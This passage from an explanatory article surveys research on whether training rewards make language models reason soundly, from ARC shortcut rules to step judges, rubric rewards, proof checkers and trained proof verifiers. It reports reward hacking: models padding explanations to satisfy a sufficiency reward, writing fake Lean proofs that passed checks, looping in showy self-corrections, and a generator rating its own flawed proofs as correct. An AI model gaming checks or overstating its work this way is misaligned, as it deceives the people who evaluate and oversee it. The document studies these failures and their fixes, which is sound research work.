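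Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a peculiarity in how older models were trained and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. All six models in the April 2026 study predate GPT-5.5, so it neither supports nor contradicts him. Kambhampati says newer models can follow steps for longer but probably still do not learn the underlying algorithm in most cases. A rerun on current models with increasingly tall towers would test both claims.

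### Shortcuts in grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests whether a model can discover a rule, whereas the Tower of Hanoi tests how long it can follow a known procedure. Each ARC puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around ideas such as "inside and outside", and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid.

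OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it received them as numbers and could run Python code, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that appeared least often, sorted their code numbers and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it would probably fail if the same colours had different numbers.

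The comparison with people is imperfect. The people saw pictures, so they could not have used the code numbers, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. A model's stated rule may also differ from the method it used, although the two agreed in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined. When the models received pictures, scores underestimated the models instead. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

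Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer open models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Qwen must therefore have got about half the grids right, on average, on the puzzles it did not fully solve. It may have found rules that worked only on some grids, or found the right rule and applied it unreliably. The models' internal activity grouped puzzles by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the specific rules differed. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than individual puzzles.

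Stronger models also struggled in unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, gives a model an interactive game without explaining the rules. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one game in which GPT-5.5 noticed that objects moved as mirror images but kept considering other explanations, including Tetris and Pong. Opus 4.7 was more likely to settle on a false theory and act on it. These games test exploration as well as reasoning, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

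### Research problems solved in 2026

The strongest evidence that learned reasoning can carry over comes from problems nobody had solved before. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several important ones in mathematics that AI agents (language models with access to tools) have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training, so they are very unlikely to have supplied the missing ideas.

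A proof also avoids a weakness of the answer-only tests in earlier sections, because the derivation is the result. In a formal system such as Lean, a program checks every step, so an unsound derivation cannot pass by reaching the right conclusion. But the program does not check the reasoning that led to the proof, so a system that makes a thousand attempts and keeps the one that passes will produce a valid proof even if most of its reasoning is bad. Mitchell and Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that one reason for recent successes is software built around a model to guide and check its output. That does not explain the unit distance proof if, as Bubeck says, the model produced it without such help.

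Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished physics calculations that would typically take a world expert up to a day. Without internet access, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each got 92% of the answers right. With internet access, GPT-6-Astra got 98%. To the researchers' knowledge, none of the answers was publicly available at the time.

Most of the problems required applying a known technique in a new setting. One asked for a four-dimensional version of a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions. A physicist who co-wrote the published version needed about a day to adapt it. The models lost little accuracy without the internet, which suggests that they remember much of the literature, so recall probably plays a part. But a model still has to change the equations correctly and solve them, which is a form of transfer.

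Only the final answers counted towards the score. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, cautions that a matching number does not prove an analytical argument valid. But the answers scored here were long decimals or sequences of numbers that a model could hardly guess. The chance that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer, which Wen and colleagues' theorem calls β, must therefore be very low unless the answer has leaked. Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leaks, because some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

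The research results show that the strongest models can produce valid and new derivations where someone can check the outcome. They provide much less evidence about smaller models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, solved 54% of the physics problems with internet access and 50% without, and the distilled chemistry student gave up about a third of its right answers when told they were wrong. The results also don't settle what happens in fields without a reliable checker, where developers cannot easily reward correct answers or count failures. Even in physics, Chandra and colleagues had seen no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent as of October 2026. They point out that research also involves building theories and choosing which questions to ask.

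A valid proof also does not show which of the model's written reasoning steps led to it. Outside researchers cannot test this on the strongest models without the models' raw reasoning traces.

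## Can training be changed so that the steps count?

Outcome rewards can favour sound steps indirectly, and Pang and Wang encouraged derivation just by changing the training problems. Training can also reward the steps directly, but something then has to judge them, and a model may learn to satisfy the judge without reasoning any better.

### Human labels for each step

Training with feedback on steps predates today's reasoning models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with rewards for answers, using school word problems and a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers trained an outcome judge to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and a step judge on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and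 either a judge or a majority vote selected one.

| How the model learned | What selected the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own attempts with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own attempts with right answers | Outcome judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Step judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |
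| From attempts the outcome judge preferred | Outcome judge | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Feedback on steps made little difference to the answers but a large difference to the derivations. The figures in the last column are rough, because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and rise to 22.8% if one was enough.

The outcome judge was trained without step labels, yet its verdicts agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcomes it was trained to predict. Wen and colleagues' theorem may explain this. If sound steps usually lead to right answers, a judge that learns to predict success will also learn to recognise sound steps. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

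According to *PRO-Step* (2026), Lightman and colleagues then showed that judging steps independently improves mathematical reasoning. Later groups replaced the human labels with automatic ones. In one method, a program restarts the model many times from a given step and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but a wrong step will score well if the model can recall the answer anyway.

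Step judges also have trouble with unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. A model trained directly against such a judge can exploit its systematic errors, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that RLVR made rewards harder to game by checking answers with a program, and that a learned step judge makes them easier to game again.

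### A marking scheme for each problem

Mang and colleagues sorted false positives into six kinds and tried to prevent them with a more specific judge. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem. Each rubric had to accept any valid method and use criteria that a marker could check. The sample rubric for proving that four points form a square gives one point for stating a strategy, six for establishing the necessary properties, and three for drawing the conclusion. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal loses points, because the shape could be a rhombus without right angles.

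Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and a four-billion-parameter judge model learned to reproduce its scores. Writing a rubric takes one Gemini call per problem, while scoring every step of about ten solutions would take around 200 calls.

The researchers compared judges by their F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged solutions that really are flawed) with recall R (the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags):

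F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The rubric judge scored 0.69 at detecting false positives, compared with 0.38 for an existing step judge and 0.55 for a small model given only a description of the six kinds of false positive. About 18% of the solutions that the rubric judge gave full marks were still false positives.

Mang and colleagues then repeated their reinforcement learning run, using the rubric score as the reward instead of the outcome. On AIME 2024, the verified pass rate with 1,024 attempts, which requires a sound derivation as well as a right answer, rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The ordinary pass rate rose from about 58% to 84%. Miracle steps, where the right expression appears with no derivation, fell from 175 cases to 50.

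Human grading of single solutions suggests a much smaller change. Graders rejected the derivation in 38% of the outcome-trained model's right answers and in 33% (153 of 457) of the rubric-trained model's. This is compatible with the larger gain in the verified pass rate, which counts a problem as solved if just one of 1,024 attempts has a sound derivation. Rubric training seems to have made sound derivations possible on many more hard problems, but the derivation behind a typical right answer became only slightly more likely to be sound.

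The fall in miracle steps may also look larger than it was because the researchers left out solutions to which Gemini gave full marks, reasoning that a rubric reward could not have corrected them. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer derivations, which leave more room for slips. In the problem about reflecting and shifting a point, the rubric-trained model proved that two rounds return any point to its starting position, then miscalculated one coordinate while checking its answer.

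### Attaching the marks to steps

Mang and colleagues' reward gives one score to a whole solution, so it rewards or penalises good and bad steps together. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often individual steps were right or wrong in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with wrong answers.

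Their rubrics come from GPT-5, which solves each problem several times and compares its successes with its failures. One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The rubric gives credit for multiplying the equations and for expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and it lists forgetting the 2 as a pitfall. A judge model decides whether each item applies and to which step. The advantage of a token in step k of attempt i is then

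A = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r) + (d_{k,i} − mean(d_k)) / std(d_k)

where r is the outcome reward and d_k is the rubric score for step k, compared across attempts at the same problem.

Suppose the rubric gives credit for a correct first product in the earlier group of eight attempts at 23 × 17. Five of the attempts included a first product, and four of those products were correct, so the second term is +0.5 for "23 × 10 = 230" and −2 for "23 × 10 = 240".

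| First step | Final answer | Advantage from the outcome | Advantage with the step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 10 = 230 | Right | +1 | +1.5 |
| 23 × 10 = 240 | Right | +1 | −1 |
| 23 × 10 = 230 | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 |

Training now discourages the wrong product even though the answer was right, and it penalises the correct product in the failed attempt less.

This method brought Qwen3-8B to an average of 72.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 69.0% for a single rubric score per solution and 67.3% for a strong outcome-only method. Xie and colleagues also report that the "faithful reasoning rate" on AIME 2025, the share of problems with a right answer and no wrong step, rose from 34.5% with a single score to 46.7% with step scores. Those rates are 10 of 29 problems and 14 of 30, so the difference could be chance. Most of it also comes from extra right answers. All 14 right answers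 had entirely correct steps with step scores, compared with 10 of 12 with a single score.

Rewarding the process can also encourage a model to look careful. The model trained with a single rubric score wrote an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases per response, up from 0.9 before training, and 48.1% of its responses looped. On a problem about seating eight people in 16 chairs, it corrected itself 63 times and never gave an answer. When training used step scores, the average was 14.8 phrases and 26.5% of responses looped. Xie and colleagues think the single score rewarded visible effort. However, they did not report these counts for a model trained only on outcomes, and reinforcement learning alone can make such phrases more common.

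### Steps that match a worked solution

A program can judge steps without a language model if it has a worked solution to compare them with. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K's school word problems. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They also tried mixtures of this reward and an outcome reward. The last column shows how many traces in a sample of 45 questions were logically well formed.

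| Reward | Accuracy | Well-formed traces |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Half and half | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

The process reward alone gave the best accuracy and the worst traces, although the abstract claims an improvement in both. The model often repeated steps or contradicted itself. The reward checked whether a number was among the expected ones, not whether it followed from the previous line, so the model could be rewarded for correct sums in an incoherent argument. Adding a small share of outcome reward seems to have helped, but 45 questions are too few to rank the mixtures of the two rewards.

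### Rewarding dependence on the trace

All these rewards concern whether the steps are valid. Yu and colleagues, who introduced the scores for causal importance (CIR) and sufficiency (SR), tried to make models use their traces and write them clearly enough for an outsider to follow.

Their first remedy is a small amount of fine-tuning before RLVR. They took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write out its reasoning as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the small Qwen model on these traces, without the final answers, and ran RLVR as before.

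| Worked traces | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no worked traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. As in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with Llama, a few examples probably taught the model useful behavior that the rewards could then strengthen.

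The second remedy needs no examples from a stronger model. Yu and colleagues simply added one of the two scores to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome + α·SR, or reward = outcome + β·CIR

With α or β set to 1, the scores rose and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Rewarding one score generally raised the other too. On tasks where the model almost never succeeded, the extra reward did not reliably help, because it contains no information about how to solve them.

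A model could raise its CIR without needing its trace. The score is higher the later the answer becomes likely, so a model that can solve an easy problem internally would score higher by committing to an answer later. That might help someone who monitors the trace, but mistakes in steps the model didn't need could then affect the answer. CIR also doesn't measure whether the answer is right. If all attempts at a question fail, only the extra reward distinguishes them, so training favours the wrong answer that depends most on its trace.

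SR has a different weakness, which is that a trace can pass by repeating the question. To test for this, Yu and colleagues removed paraphrases of the question and scored the traces again. The improvement remained, so repetition does not explain it.

### When a reward for sufficiency goes wrong

Other kinds of padding can still defeat a sufficiency reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program can compute exactly which reasons are right. A security policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the model explains each decision by citing features. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

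The true reward is essentially an F1 score. If three features determine a decision and the model cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it also cites five irrelevant features, recall is still 1 but precision falls to 3/8, so the score is 0.55. A reward for sufficiency gives both explanations the maximum score, because both include the three features that determine the decision.

When the researchers trained a model with four billion weights on the sufficiency reward, it learned to cite more features. Its sufficiency score reached 0.94, but its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.87 on average. Rewarding only the decision taught the model almost nothing, because it already made the right decision every time. In 137 of 150 training steps, all its attempts earned the same reward.

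The harm from the sufficiency reward recurred in all ten repeat runs and was clear in seven, though its size varied. A language model judge did no harm in this experiment, so an imperfect judge need not ruin training. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the judge ranks explanations in the right order and whether the model can easily produce the behaviour the judge overrates.

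### Proof checkers

Formal mathematics also offers an exact check on each step. In Lean, a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and most training with Lean rewards a proof only if all of it passes. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also use Lean's error messages to score individual tactics. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get one score and everything from the error onwards gets another. The first token of each tactic then receives

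A = A_outcome + (tactic score − share of attempts that succeeded)

and the other tokens receive A_outcome alone.

The gains were modest. With 64 attempts at each problem, a prover called STP-Lean solved 56.7% of MiniF2F, a standard test, before this training and 59.2% after it. On the harder ProofNet, its score stayed at about 19%. One limitation is that a model could earn credit in failed proofs for legal steps that lead nowhere, because Lean can check whether a tactic is legal but not whether it helps.

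Models have also produced invalid proofs that passed the checks. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes how this happened when a tactic sometimes failed to report the placeholder that stands for a missing proof. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that its model learned during training to write fake proofs that satisfied the existing checks. The developers wrote a program to inspect the structure of each proof for cheating, corrected the reward and resumed training from an earlier point, which largely suppressed the fakes. Such faults are easier to fix than those of a learned judge, because a developer can find the exact gap and close it.

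Even a perfect checker checks only the formal proof. Kim and Yun's models write formal proofs directly, but when a model first works through a problem in ordinary language, that reasoning goes unchecked, as it does in ordinary RLVR.

### Trained verifiers for ordinary proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the verifier, to grade such proofs and used its grades as the reward for a second model, the generator. Experts first scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier then critiqued and scored each proof, and received more reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

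This reward had the same weakness as an outcome reward, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the flaws in a critique were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

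The generator had a related fault. When it assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even if the verifier could easily find mistakes. Shao and colleagues made it grade each proof it wrote and rewarded the grade as well:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table assumes that m is 1, which favors the false claims.

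| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Unlike in ordinary RLVR, a self-check here earns a reward for being accurate, including when it reveals a failure.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The researchers then had the verifier examine each new proof many times and kept only the criticisms that the meta-verifier confirmed. Automatic labels produced this way replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training.

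The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the model had learned more than how to get high scores from its verifier. It needed a great deal of computation. It started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems is less convincing because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

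Shao and colleagues did not train a matching model on final answers alone, so their results do not show how much of the success came from rewarding the derivation. The verifier, like a proof checker, grades only the finished proof, not the reasoning that preceded it.
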